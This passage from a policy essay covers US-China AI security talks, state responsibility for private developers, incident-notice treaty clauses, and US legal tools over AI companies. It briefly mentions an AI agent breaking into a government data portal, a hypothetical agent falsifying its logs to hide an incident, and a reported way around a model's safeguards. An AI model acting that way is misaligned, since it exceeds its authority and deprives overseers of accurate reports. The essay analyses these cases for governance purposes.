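Company experts might also reveal too much. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), from the research organisation RAND, notes that a test of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks can also help train a model for them. RAND therefore prefers talks on risk management and incident reporting to technical cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to centre on testing methods, and RAND's example is a good reason for the two governments to agree beforehand which methods their experts may describe.

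Antitrust law is another difficulty. American companies cannot legally agree with competitors to restrict what they sell, and a safety motive does not automatically exempt them. If OpenAI, Google and Alibaba promised one another to withhold some kind of model, a customer or smaller rival could sue. Government encouragement might not protect them. Chinese makers of vitamin C told American courts that their government had required them to coordinate export prices, but the litigation still lasted sixteen years. The case reached the Supreme Court before an appeals court ordered it dismissed in 2021. Companies run less risk if each makes its promise separately, to its own government or to the public.

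A company has no authority to bind a state, so it can promise only what it will do itself. An American company that tried to settle a dispute with Beijing on its country's behalf could violate the Logan Act of 1799, although prosecutors have never won a conviction under that law.

### Anthropic's refusal in Singapore

Companies make decisions with diplomatic consequences whether or not governments invite them to negotiate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos, was so good at finding flaws in software that the company would not release it publicly. It gave access to the US government and more than 40 organisations so that they could repair their systems. According to La Nación, a representative of a Chinese think tank then approached Anthropic staff in Singapore, on the sidelines of a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace meeting, and pressed them to give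 China access too. Anthropic refused. MacCarthy and Schonander attribute the refusal to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally.

The request was unofficial, but American officials thought the Chinese government had almost certainly approved it. Chinese officials could argue that they needed such models to find weaknesses in their own critical infrastructure. Anthropic's answer therefore affected how well China could defend itself, and the White House learned of the exchange only afterwards. This time the company's choice agreed with American policy. In June 2026 the US government took much of that choice away by ordering Anthropic to limit access to US citizens (Albergotti, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, 2026). By August Beijing was rebuking Anthropic while setting its terms for the government dialogue (Deccan Chronicle, *China Rebukes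 Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026).

The episode shows a practical problem with company diplomacy between the US and China. Anthropic was speaking for itself, while the Chinese visitor may have been speaking for a government. Neither could be sure how far the other's answer would commit anyone else.

### Unofficial talks and parallel company pledges

The Singapore meeting was one of many unofficial dialogues in which scholars, former officials and sometimes company staff discuss what governments are not ready to negotiate. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run one on AI and national security since 2019. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, say it helped prepare for the Geneva meeting. Siddiqui and colleagues record that, in another series of dialogues, American, Chinese and other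 scientists agreed on red lines that AI systems should not cross, including copying themselves without human approval and deceiving regulators.

RAND's history of nuclear locks offers another reason to maintain such contacts. The United States shared information with the Soviet Union on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. RAND's analysts think earlier contact between experts helped, and that its absence hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. A few cases cannot establish this, because US political relations with the three countries also differed. Still, unofficial talks take few resources, and they would be a good place to test definitions of an incident before either government has to defend one. But an approach on the sidelines in Singapore made American officials more suspicious of Beijing.

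The Frontier AI Safety Commitments are the main example of companies making promises in parallel. Zhipu and 15 other companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, adopted them in Seoul on 21 May 2024, a week after the Geneva talks. Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. Each also promised to publish its framework for doing so before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

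At Seoul, American and Chinese companies signed a shared text, which the Geneva delegations had not produced. But the companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that fell short. Most of the large American signatories had published frameworks by the Paris summit or soon after, but Zhipu had not. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, made a separate set of safety commitments through a Chinese industry association. These had much in common with the Seoul pledges, which suggests that companies will accept similar promises in parallel when each side can call them its own.

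It would be sensible for officials to negotiate and sign the agreement, with cleared engineers from several developers advising their own country's delegation. At least one engineer should come from a company that publishes open weights, so that the delegation does not hear only from companies that sell closed models. Unofficial talks could work on definitions, and company pledges could cover testing while the governments negotiate. But if an American or Chinese AI agent broke into a network in the other country, that country's government would complain to the other government rather than to the developer, and what it could demand would depend on the agreement's wording.

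### When a state answers for a private company

Attribution is the legal term for treating the conduct of a person or company as the conduct of a state. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, published the most widely used rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its ministries and armed forces, even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for a private company's conduct in a few cases: when the company was exercising public powers that the law gave it, when it was acting on the government's instructions or under its direction or control, or when the government later adopts the conduct as its own.

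The International Court of Justice has applied the control test strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not attribute their abuses to the United States because the evidence did not show that American officials had controlled the operations in which the abuses occurred. By that standard, if an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry's network without any official's involvement, the break-in would not be attributed to the United States, even if the Pentagon were one of the developer's customers. Similarly, a Chinese company's conduct would not be attributed to China merely because the state owned shares in the company. But if an army ran the agent, its government could hardly excuse itself by saying that the software had disobeyed, since it would be responsible for a soldier who disobeyed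 orders.

A state may still be at fault for failing to restrain a company, because it has a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to stop private actors on its territory from harming other states. The classic case concerned a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible and in 1941 set operating rules for the smelter. In 2010 the International Court of Justice, ruling on a pulp mill in Uruguay, said that a state must adopt suitable rules and enforce them vigilantly on private operators. A state that does both has met its duty even if a company still causes harm.

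It is unclear how far this duty extends to computer networks. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, with American and Chinese members, agreed that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for wrongful cyber acts. But this norm is voluntary, and the United States has since said it does not see enough state practice to treat due diligence as a general legal obligation. A drafter who wants both governments to police their developers should write that duty into the agreement.

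These rules also apply only when a state is legally bound. The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the September 2026 texts are political commitments, so breaking one would damage trust and perhaps provoke sanctions, but would not by itself break international law. If a promise were binding, neither government could excuse a breach by pointing to its domestic law. For example, if a president made a binding promise that American developers would report incidents, and Congress never required them to, the United States would be responsible if they failed to report.

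### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

During the Cold War the superpowers once agreed in advance to take responsibility for what private companies did in space. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed a UN declaration that would have allowed only states to operate there. The United States could not accept this because in July it had launched Telstar, a communications satellite owned and paid for by the telephone company AT&T, and in August Congress authorised a private corporation, Comsat, to run a commercial satellite system.

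The United States and the Soviet Union compromised in a 1963 UN declaration and repeated the terms in Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Private companies may operate in space, but their state bears international responsibility for what they do there and must provide "authorization and continuing supervision". The United States accepted this responsibility so that its companies could operate in space. Lawyers still disagree about whether Article VI makes every private act in space an act of the state or only imposes an unusually strict duty to supervise. On either reading, it is much harder for a government to argue that a company acted on its own than it would be under the ordinary rules.

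The United States could accept this partly because private space activity is easy to license. A satellite operator needs a rocket, a launch site and radio frequencies, and it cannot get them secretly. Supervision still fails sometimes. In January 2018 the American start-up Swarm Technologies put four tiny satellites into orbit on an Indian rocket after the US communications regulator had refused permission. The regulator feared that other operators could not track the satellites reliably. It discovered the launch afterwards, and the company paid a $900,000 penalty.

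China has already used Article VI against the United States over a private company. In December 2021 it told the UN that its space station had twice had to avoid satellites from SpaceX's Starlink network that year, and pointed out that states are responsible for their companies' activities in space. The United States replied that neither encounter had met its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it would have alerted China directly if one had. The two governments disagreed about when a close approach is serious enough to require notice, not about who was responsible for SpaceX, and the same disagreement could easily arise over AI incidents.

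An AI equivalent of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty would give Beijing and Washington a clear place to take complaints, but it would be much harder to honour than the original. Each government would have to authorise and supervise AI systems that millions of customers use, and open-weight publishers could not recall a model if the government withdrew permission. Licensing only the few companies that train frontier models would be more practical, but it would leave out many of the people who run agents.

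### The 2015 promise on commercial cyber theft

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping made a much narrower promise about conduct that often involved private hackers. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also agreed to respond to each other's requests for help with cybercrime, as far as their own laws allowed, and set up a hotline for disputes over those requests.

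The wording suited both governments because it covered only their own behaviour. The United States said it already did not steal secrets for its companies, so the promise did not require it to change its behaviour. China did not have to guarantee that no Chinese hacker would attack an American company. But because the wording included "knowingly" and referred to commercial advantage, a complainant had to show what officials knew and intended, as well as who had broken in.

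The number of known intrusions fell, but the decline began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the promise. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye, reviewed 262 intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that FireEye believed worked from China or in support of Chinese state interests. The number of networks with an active intrusion dropped from about 60 a month at the start of that period to fewer than ten in the spring of 2016.

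FireEye's analysts attributed much of the fall in hacking to other causes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and bringing their hackers under tighter central control. The United States had indicted five Chinese officers for commercial hacking in May 2014 and was threatening sanctions in 2015. The remaining hackers may also have become harder to detect, so FireEye's data may overstate the fall. FireEye counted groups by their apparent location and purpose and did not claim to know which ones took orders from officials, so its figures cannot establish whether the Chinese government kept its promise. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported that hackers it tied to the Chinese state tried to break into seven American technology and pharmaceutical companies in the weeks after the promise.

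The promise may have helped keep the numbers down for a time. In 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, still thought it had reduced the theft at first, but said China was by then well outside its terms.

Later indictments show how contractors made it harder to judge whether China had kept its promise. In 2017 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking Siemens, Moody's Analytics and the navigation company Trimble. Some of the Trimble theft took place within months of the promise. Private researchers had connected Boyusec to China's Ministry of State Security, but the prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government in the indictment. In 2018 prosecutors charged two employees of another company with hacking and said they had worked with the ministry's Tianjin bureau. American officials called that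 hacking a breach of China's commitment. In 2020 prosecutors charged two hackers who, they said, worked sometimes for the ministry and sometimes for their own profit.

Prosecutors described a still looser arrangement in 2025, when they charged employees of the Chinese contractor i-Soon. They said the company hacked some targets at the request of security agencies and others on its own initiative, then offered the stolen data to officials. It would be hard to say when buying such data becomes support for the theft. A promise covering only conduct that officials direct or knowingly support gives them a reason to let contractors act first. China has denied the accusations, and an indictment is not proof, but the case illustrates the range of arrangements a government can have with a contractor while keeping its distance.

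### One incident clause in three strengths

The OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government data portal is a useful test case for a notice clause. Suppose the portal had been Chinese and no American official was involved. Bessent has described the channel as one for "serious incidents", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), and Triolo thinks unauthorised access by an autonomous agent is a likely trigger. Assume, then, that both governments agree this incident qualifies.

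The weakest clause covers the government's own conduct:

> Each Party shall notify the other without delay when its government learns of a serious AI incident that began in its territory and affects the other Party.

A stronger version also requires best efforts to make developers report:

> Each Party shall take all reasonable measures, including legislation, to have developers in its territory report serious AI incidents promptly. It shall pass on without delay any report that concerns the other Party.

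The strongest guarantees the result:

> Each Party guarantees that the other will receive notice, within 72 hours, of any serious AI incident that begins in its territory and affects the other. The Party where the incident begins is responsible for any failure to give notice, whether or not its government knew of the incident.

The table shows whether the American government would have kept each promise.

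| What happens after the break-in | Own conduct | Best efforts | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer reports the next day, and officials tell Beijing at once | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| The developer reports, but officials keep the report to themselves | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| The developer stays silent, and no law requires it to report | Kept | Probably broken | Broken |
| The developer stays silent in breach of a law that the government enforces | Kept | Probably kept | Broken |
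| The agent falsifies its logs, and the developer notices nothing for a month | Kept | Kept, if the monitoring rules were reasonable | Broken |

Either president could carry out the first clause by instructing his own officials. It also covers incidents at private developers, which a clause limited to government-run systems would miss. But officials could avoid the duty by not asking developers what had happened. An American administration might choose not to ask if it worried about embarrassing an American company in front of Beijing. A Chinese official might similarly prefer not to know where a contractor got its data.

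The second clause would require a government to try to find out. The other government could judge part of that effort by reading the reporting law and watching whether companies that ignored it were penalized. The two governments would still argue over what effort is reasonable. China could complain that American penalties were trivial, and the United States could complain that Chinese regulators acted only when it suited the Party. But these arguments would be about public measures, which are easier to discuss than what an official secretly knew.

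The third clause seems safest for the country on the receiving end and would remove all argument over fault, but a government could sign it only by accepting that it would sometimes break it. In the last row of the table, for example, no one in the United States knows that there is anything to report. After a few breaches, the other side might treat the rest of the agreement as worthless. A drafter who still wants a clause this strong should not rely on the word "ensure", because in a 2011 opinion on deep-sea mining, an international tribunal read a state's duty to ensure that its companies complied as a duty to make its best efforts.

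The first two clauses work best together, so that officials immediately pass on whatever they know and also take reasonable steps to learn more. They should include a sentence stating that giving notice is not an admission of responsibility for the incident. A state can become responsible for private conduct by adopting it as its own. Reporting a break-in is very different from approving it, but without this sentence cautious lawyers on both sides would have a reason to delay the notice.

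### How ambitious the talks should be

American commentators disagree about whether the governments should attempt even this much. Chris McGuire, who worked on China and technology at the National Security Council under Biden, wants the most. MacCarthy and Schonander report that he hopes for safety agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development in exchange for modest constraints on American capabilities. He would keep chip export controls out of the talks. But after the September summit, he said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship could support, according to VOA. Mutual constraints would also face all the difficulties of limits on training.

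Triolo does not expect arms control, but he wants the two governments to set up a crisis mechanism and define red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. He told VOA that both governments would first need to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for notifying each other. In effect, this is the best-efforts clause applied to more subjects.

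Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who organised the Singapore meeting, proposes parallel action, in which each country would test models and adopt safety measures for its own reasons, whether or not the other did the same. MacCarthy and Schonander build on this by proposing regular exchanges between government technical experts on a short list of risks, with no binding treaty and, for now, no shared norms. In their view, the 2024 nuclear statement worked this way, because each side already wanted to keep humans in control and the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it.

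This approach avoids much of the trouble with private companies, because nobody has to promise what a developer will do, and a president who loses a vote in Congress breaks no agreement. It suits testing before release, which each country has its own reasons to require, but it suits incident notice less well. A government may require its developers to report incidents for domestic reasons, but it has little reason to send embarrassing reports to a rival unless it expects the rival to do the same. MacCarthy and Schonander allow for "perhaps" a commitment to make contact when something urgent happens. The governments went at least that far two months later, when they agreed on a channel for incidents.

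R Street advises talking but signing nothing. It cites two precedents. Japan abandoned the naval limits it had accepted in 1922 and built freely, after its rivals had planned their fleets around the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and secretly built a vast programme. The institute argues that an AI agreement would be worse because outsiders cannot tell a compliant research programme from a cheating one. These are good reasons to distrust a limit on training that neither side can check. They apply less to an agreement to report incidents, because a country gives up no capabilities by reporting an accident and gains little military advantage by concealing it.

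R Street itself recommends crisis channels and praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. But the two governments set up that hotline through a memorandum, signed in Geneva in June 1963, with an annex specifying the cable route, the teleprinters and how they would exchange encoding equipment. Somebody will have to settle similar details in writing for the incident channel. Each country's own law will have to require developers to report, because neither government can create that requirement by signing an agreement with the other.

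## Give American developers a duty to comply

A developer that ignored a president's promise to Beijing would embarrass the president, but no American court could fine the developer unless domestic law also required it to comply.

### How a promise to Beijing becomes American law

A president can make a binding international agreement in three ways. He can sign a treaty and ask the Senate to approve it by a two-thirds vote. He can ask both houses of Congress to approve an agreement by simple majorities, as presidents do with most trade deals. Or he can make an executive agreement on his own authority, as Nixon did with the 1972 naval agreement. The Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, but courts enforce a treaty directly only if it is "self-executing", meaning it takes effect as domestic law without further legislation.

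*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) shows what happens when that legislation is missing. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. A treaty ratified by the United States required the police to tell him that he could contact his consulate, but they never did. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that American courts had to review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told the state courts to comply, but Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that the United States had an international obligation, but held that the treaties behind it were not self-executing and that the president could not turn them into domestic law alone. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, which put the United States in breach.

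A clause on AI incidents would almost certainly have the same weakness. If each party promises to "take all reasonable measures, including legislation", a judge will conclude that the promise depends on later legislation. Until that legislation passed, a developer would have no duty under the treaty to report incidents, even if two-thirds of the Senate had approved it.

Presidents have occasionally affected companies' rights through an executive agreement alone. To end the Iran hostage crisis in 1981, the US government suspended American companies' lawsuits against Iran. The Supreme Court upheld this in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* because Congress had long accepted that presidents settle such claims. Presidents have no comparable tradition of ordering software companies to report accidents, so a drafter should not rely on this case.

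Congress must also word the implementing law carefully. After the United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress made it a crime for any person to use a chemical weapon, and defined the term broadly enough to include many household products. Federal prosecutors used the law against Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car door, mailbox and doorknob of a woman pregnant by Bond's husband, leaving the woman with a burned thumb. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices rejected the prosecution. Six held that the law did not cover a local assault, because Congress had not clearly said it wanted to take over ordinary crimes from the states. The other three thought the law covered Bond's actions but that Congress had no power to apply it to her.

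*Bond* poses little threat to a law on frontier developers, because their business crosses state and national borders and so falls within Congress's power over commerce. But it suggests that judges might narrow a law requiring "any person" to report "any harmful use of AI". A safer law would specify which developers must report, which incidents they must report and how soon.

A statute that used the term "super intelligence" would also have to define it, because the term is as ambiguous there as in the September texts. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to adopt the term where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days.

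The chemical convention also shows why Congress should pass a law before the United States makes an international commitment. The United States signed the convention in January 1993, the Senate approved it in April 1997, and Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998. In the 18 months between Senate approval and the law, the government had obligations it could not fully impose on American chemical companies. Congress could, on purely domestic grounds, require AI developers to report serious incidents, as California already does. A later executive agreement would commit American officials only to pass on information they were already receiving.

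### Six instruments, from the strongest to the weakest

Stronger measures do not always take longer than weaker ones. A president who does not want to wait for Congress can use powers it has already given him, or ask companies to cooperate.

| Instrument | What it can make a developer do | How quickly | How the developer can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Test models, report incidents, or obtain a licence before release | Usually months or years | Lobby against the bill, then challenge the law in court |
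| Export controls | Keep a model from foreigners unless it has a licence | Within hours | Ask for an exemption, or argue that officials exceeded their powers |
| Defense Production Act | Put government orders first, and hand over information | Days or weeks | Argue that the demand goes beyond the Act |
| Procurement conditions | Accept the government's terms or lose its business | Days for a new demand, months to replace a supplier | Refuse the contract, and sue if officials retaliate |
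| Executive order | Nothing without a statute behind it, since it instructs government agencies | A day | Decline to take part |
| Voluntary accord | Nothing | As soon as the companies agree | Refuse to sign, or stop complying |

The First Amendment may limit even a statute. In a brief supporting Anthropic against the government, FIRE (2026), a free-speech organisation, and several allied groups argued that the amendment protects the company's design choices, including the safeguards in its Claude models. If judges accepted that argument, a developer could resist a law that dictated how its model answers users. A duty to report incidents would be easier to defend, because courts often allow laws that require businesses to disclose plain facts.

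### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government showed how fast it can act when it used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026. The company released two models on Tuesday 9 June, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Mythos 5 succeeded the Mythos model that Anthropic had withheld from the public in April, and again only a limited group could use it. Fable 5 was a version for the general public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses. The next day, Anthropic called for the government to have the power to stop models with unacceptable risks, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

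The Commerce Department acted two days later, using a power Congress had designed for something else. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, it told Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from both models, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) says another American company had warned officials of a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. According to NewsGhana's *US Order Forces Anthropic to Shut Two AI Models* (2026), Anthropic disputed the danger, claiming that the method had revealed only minor, known flaws and that people could push rival models to do much the same.

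On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly lifted the order. He allowed "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. On 30 June the department ended the order, according to the tracking service Digital Policy Alert (2026). The government had stopped a commercial release three days after it began, then fully reversed that decision 18 days later.

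Lutnick's letter relied on a 2018 statute that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

Mondaq explains why this use of the powers was new. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives none of the underlying code or technology. A bill to give it power over remote access was still before Congress. The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order covered foreigners from every country, including Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, claiming that the government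 had exceeded its authority. The department has since withdrawn the order, so the courts may never settle the question. Companies would struggle to challenge a similar order anyway, because Congress exempted export-control decisions from most of the usual rules for challenging federal agencies.

The order controlled who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to repair the safeguards, test the models again or report incidents. If the company had been able to identify its foreign users, it could have blocked only them, and an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. The department could partly address this by attaching safety conditions to a licence, since few developers would willingly give up all their foreign customers. But this would impose a reporting duty only indirectly, and it would not work on a company that had already published its weights.

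Export controls would suit a promise to keep dangerous models from foreign terrorists better than a promise to report incidents. Beijing also regards them as a way to hold China back, so an American president would find it awkward to present them as the way he was keeping his word to Xi.

### The Defense Production Act and its two uses

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to put national defence orders ahead of other work and to give the government information. In October 2023 President Biden used the information power to order developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

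A president could revive the requirement within weeks and extend it to cover incidents, so it is the nearest existing substitute for a reporting law. But a developer could argue that Congress meant the power for studying the country's industrial capacity, not for permanently supervising a whole industry. The Act's main powers also expire unless Congress renews them, so a promise to Beijing meant to last for decades needs a more durable basis.

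The power over orders could help the government buy a model that a company was reluctant to sell. It is less clear whether officials could use it to make a developer build a new product, such as a model retrained without its safeguards. The power would do little to make a company withhold something, and Congress did not write it with safety in mind. The administration came close to testing these limits in February 2026, in a dispute with Anthropic about the government's own use of AI.

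### Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see directly how the department used its model.

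In the autumn of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. The company gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, because it did not think Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons and thought existing law had not caught up with AI surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a risk to the department's supply chain, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

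Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, which reached different results.

In California, the district court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. The court also found that Hegseth had misused the first law, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary". The department could buy from another supplier, but it could not impose a wider boycott. The court's permanent injunction still stands.

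On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The majority did not think that this person needed hostile intent, but the dissenting judge would have required it. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) says the judges accepted the department's fear that soldiers could die if the model refused instructions during an operation. The majority also thought the failed contract talks, rather than Anthropic's public criticism, had led to the designation, whereas the California court found the opposite.

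Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full courts rarely agree to such requests, but Morse thinks this one probably will, because since 2018 it has overturned three major rulings that favoured the executive (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). Until it does, the department can order its contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their work for it.

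Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), where he argues that armed forces cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a technology they depend on. Seventeen former national security officials, including Jake Sullivan, replied in a court filing that no company can promise to make its products safe if every safeguard the department dislikes could lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). Both concerns have merit, but Thayer's would justify choosing another supplier and is a much weaker reason to make other companies stop using Claude.

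The dispute shows that procurement gives the government strong leverage over companies that want its business. To carry out a US–China agreement, a president could write testing and reporting requirements into every federal AI contract. But a company can refuse, and Anthropic preferred to lose its contracts and go to court. Developers that sell little to the government would have even less reason to agree.

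The dispute also affects promises about weapons. Anthropic's limit on autonomous warfare made it slightly harder for the US government to break the kind of understanding on human involvement that Bessent described in November. Terms that allow "all lawful uses" do not make it harder, because an unwritten understanding with Xi does not make any military use unlawful. The president can still keep his word through orders to the armed forces, but those orders are then the only protection.

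### Executive orders and the White House Accord

The president can order the Commerce Department to test models, but he can't order a company to hand one over unless Congress has given him that power. So Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to cooperate with the government before releasing frontier models. Its details remained secret for months. On 9 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and its allies wrote to Trump asking him to publish the framework, which they described as a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

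Companies may still hesitate to refuse official requests. On 26 June, two weeks after the order against Anthropic, another developer previewed a new generation of models to officials and, at their request, released the models first to a small group whose members it had identified to the government. No law required this. The company called it a short-term step towards broader release, but it had just seen a competitor lose two products overnight. Such pressure can produce quick results, but it is a poor basis for a promise to another country because neither the company nor Beijing can know in advance what officials will request.

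The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is more public. Each company promises four layers of control. First, it will monitor its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). Second, an internal team will check that the controls work. Third, the company will bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator. Fourth, an independent committee of its board will be responsible for making sure that managers fix any problems.

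The ban on unintended hacking addresses the kind of incident most likely to alarm Beijing. But none of the four layers requires a company to report an incident to the American government, let alone help it notify another government. The internal and external reports go to the board. The accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, as Business Standard points out, so each company can choose its own auditor. The signatories promise only to meet and develop common standards. Amazon and Microsoft, which supply much of the computing power, did not sign.

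The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A legislator could cite that sentence and ask the six companies why they would oppose a law requiring what they have already promised.

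Anthropic's record gives some idea of how long voluntary promises last. In September 2023 it published a policy of pausing the training of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. It dropped that pledge about 29 months later, in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new version, Anthropic would not necessarily pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A company in a close race had an obvious reason to make that change. The Seoul commitments, which Anthropic had also joined, contain a promise similar to the one it dropped.

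But Hegseth also gave Anthropic his ultimatum on 24 February. That week the company gave up one voluntary commitment and kept two others at the risk of losing all its government business. Voluntary promises therefore have some value, but the company decides which ones to keep, and Beijing could not plan around a choice that Washington failed to predict. The pledge to pause would also have harmed Anthropic most if its rivals carried on. A law that applied to every American developer would remove much of that disadvantage, at least against American rivals.

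### Whether the government should own frontier AI

All of these instruments assume that private companies will continue to own the models. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, questioned that assumption in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would be running some kind of national project to build AI more capable than people. He thought it should, because start-ups could not protect such models from Chinese spies and technology of such military importance belonged under a public chain of command. He also argued that a government with a clear lead could offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous development. He did not consider formal nationalisation essential, since the companies might merge into the project or work for it under contract.

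Most later proposals have not called for government ownership. In November 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, but it wanted the government to fund companies and sign long-term contracts with them. Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, in *Soft Nationalization* (2024), expected the government to gain control gradually through regulation, contracts and security rules. In August 2025 the government bought nearly 10% of the chipmaker Intel but took no seat on its board. A similar stake in an AI developer would not let officials order its engineers to report an incident.

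Full government ownership would raise legal and financial problems that the drafters of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act did not face. In 1952 the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the country's steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could authorise a takeover of AI companies, but the Constitution would require fair compensation, and investors value the leading developers at hundreds of billions of dollars or more.

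Critics also doubt that a single project would be safer. Forethought, a research group, argued in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that one project would concentrate too much power in a few hands. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme could provoke China into sabotage. The second objection is especially serious for risk reduction, because each government would have to trust the other's notices while suspecting it of seeking a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner would reply that the race will happen anyway and that private companies are worse at running it. But whether a race is inevitable depends partly on what the two governments agree.

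Public ownership would restore one condition of the Cold War agreements, the government's ability to give orders. Even if a contractor ran the laboratory, as Du Pont ran Savannah River, it would have to test models and report incidents when officials told it to.

The other conditions that applied to nuclear technology would be harder to recreate. The Atomic Energy Commission had no mass market to supply, whereas a government that took over OpenAI would have to keep serving millions of customers or shut down products that many businesses depend on. Existing open-weight models would also stay in circulation, and Chinese developers would continue to publish new ones.

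Public ownership could even make two things worse. A secret government project would sell nothing, so Chinese testers would lose the access that commercial releases give them. And if a publicly owned agent broke into a Chinese ministry, the intrusion would be an act of the American state, which would make an honest notice more important but also more embarrassing to send. The United States could keep a promise to report incidents by passing a reporting law, which would be cheaper and less risky than taking ownership.

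### The next Congress

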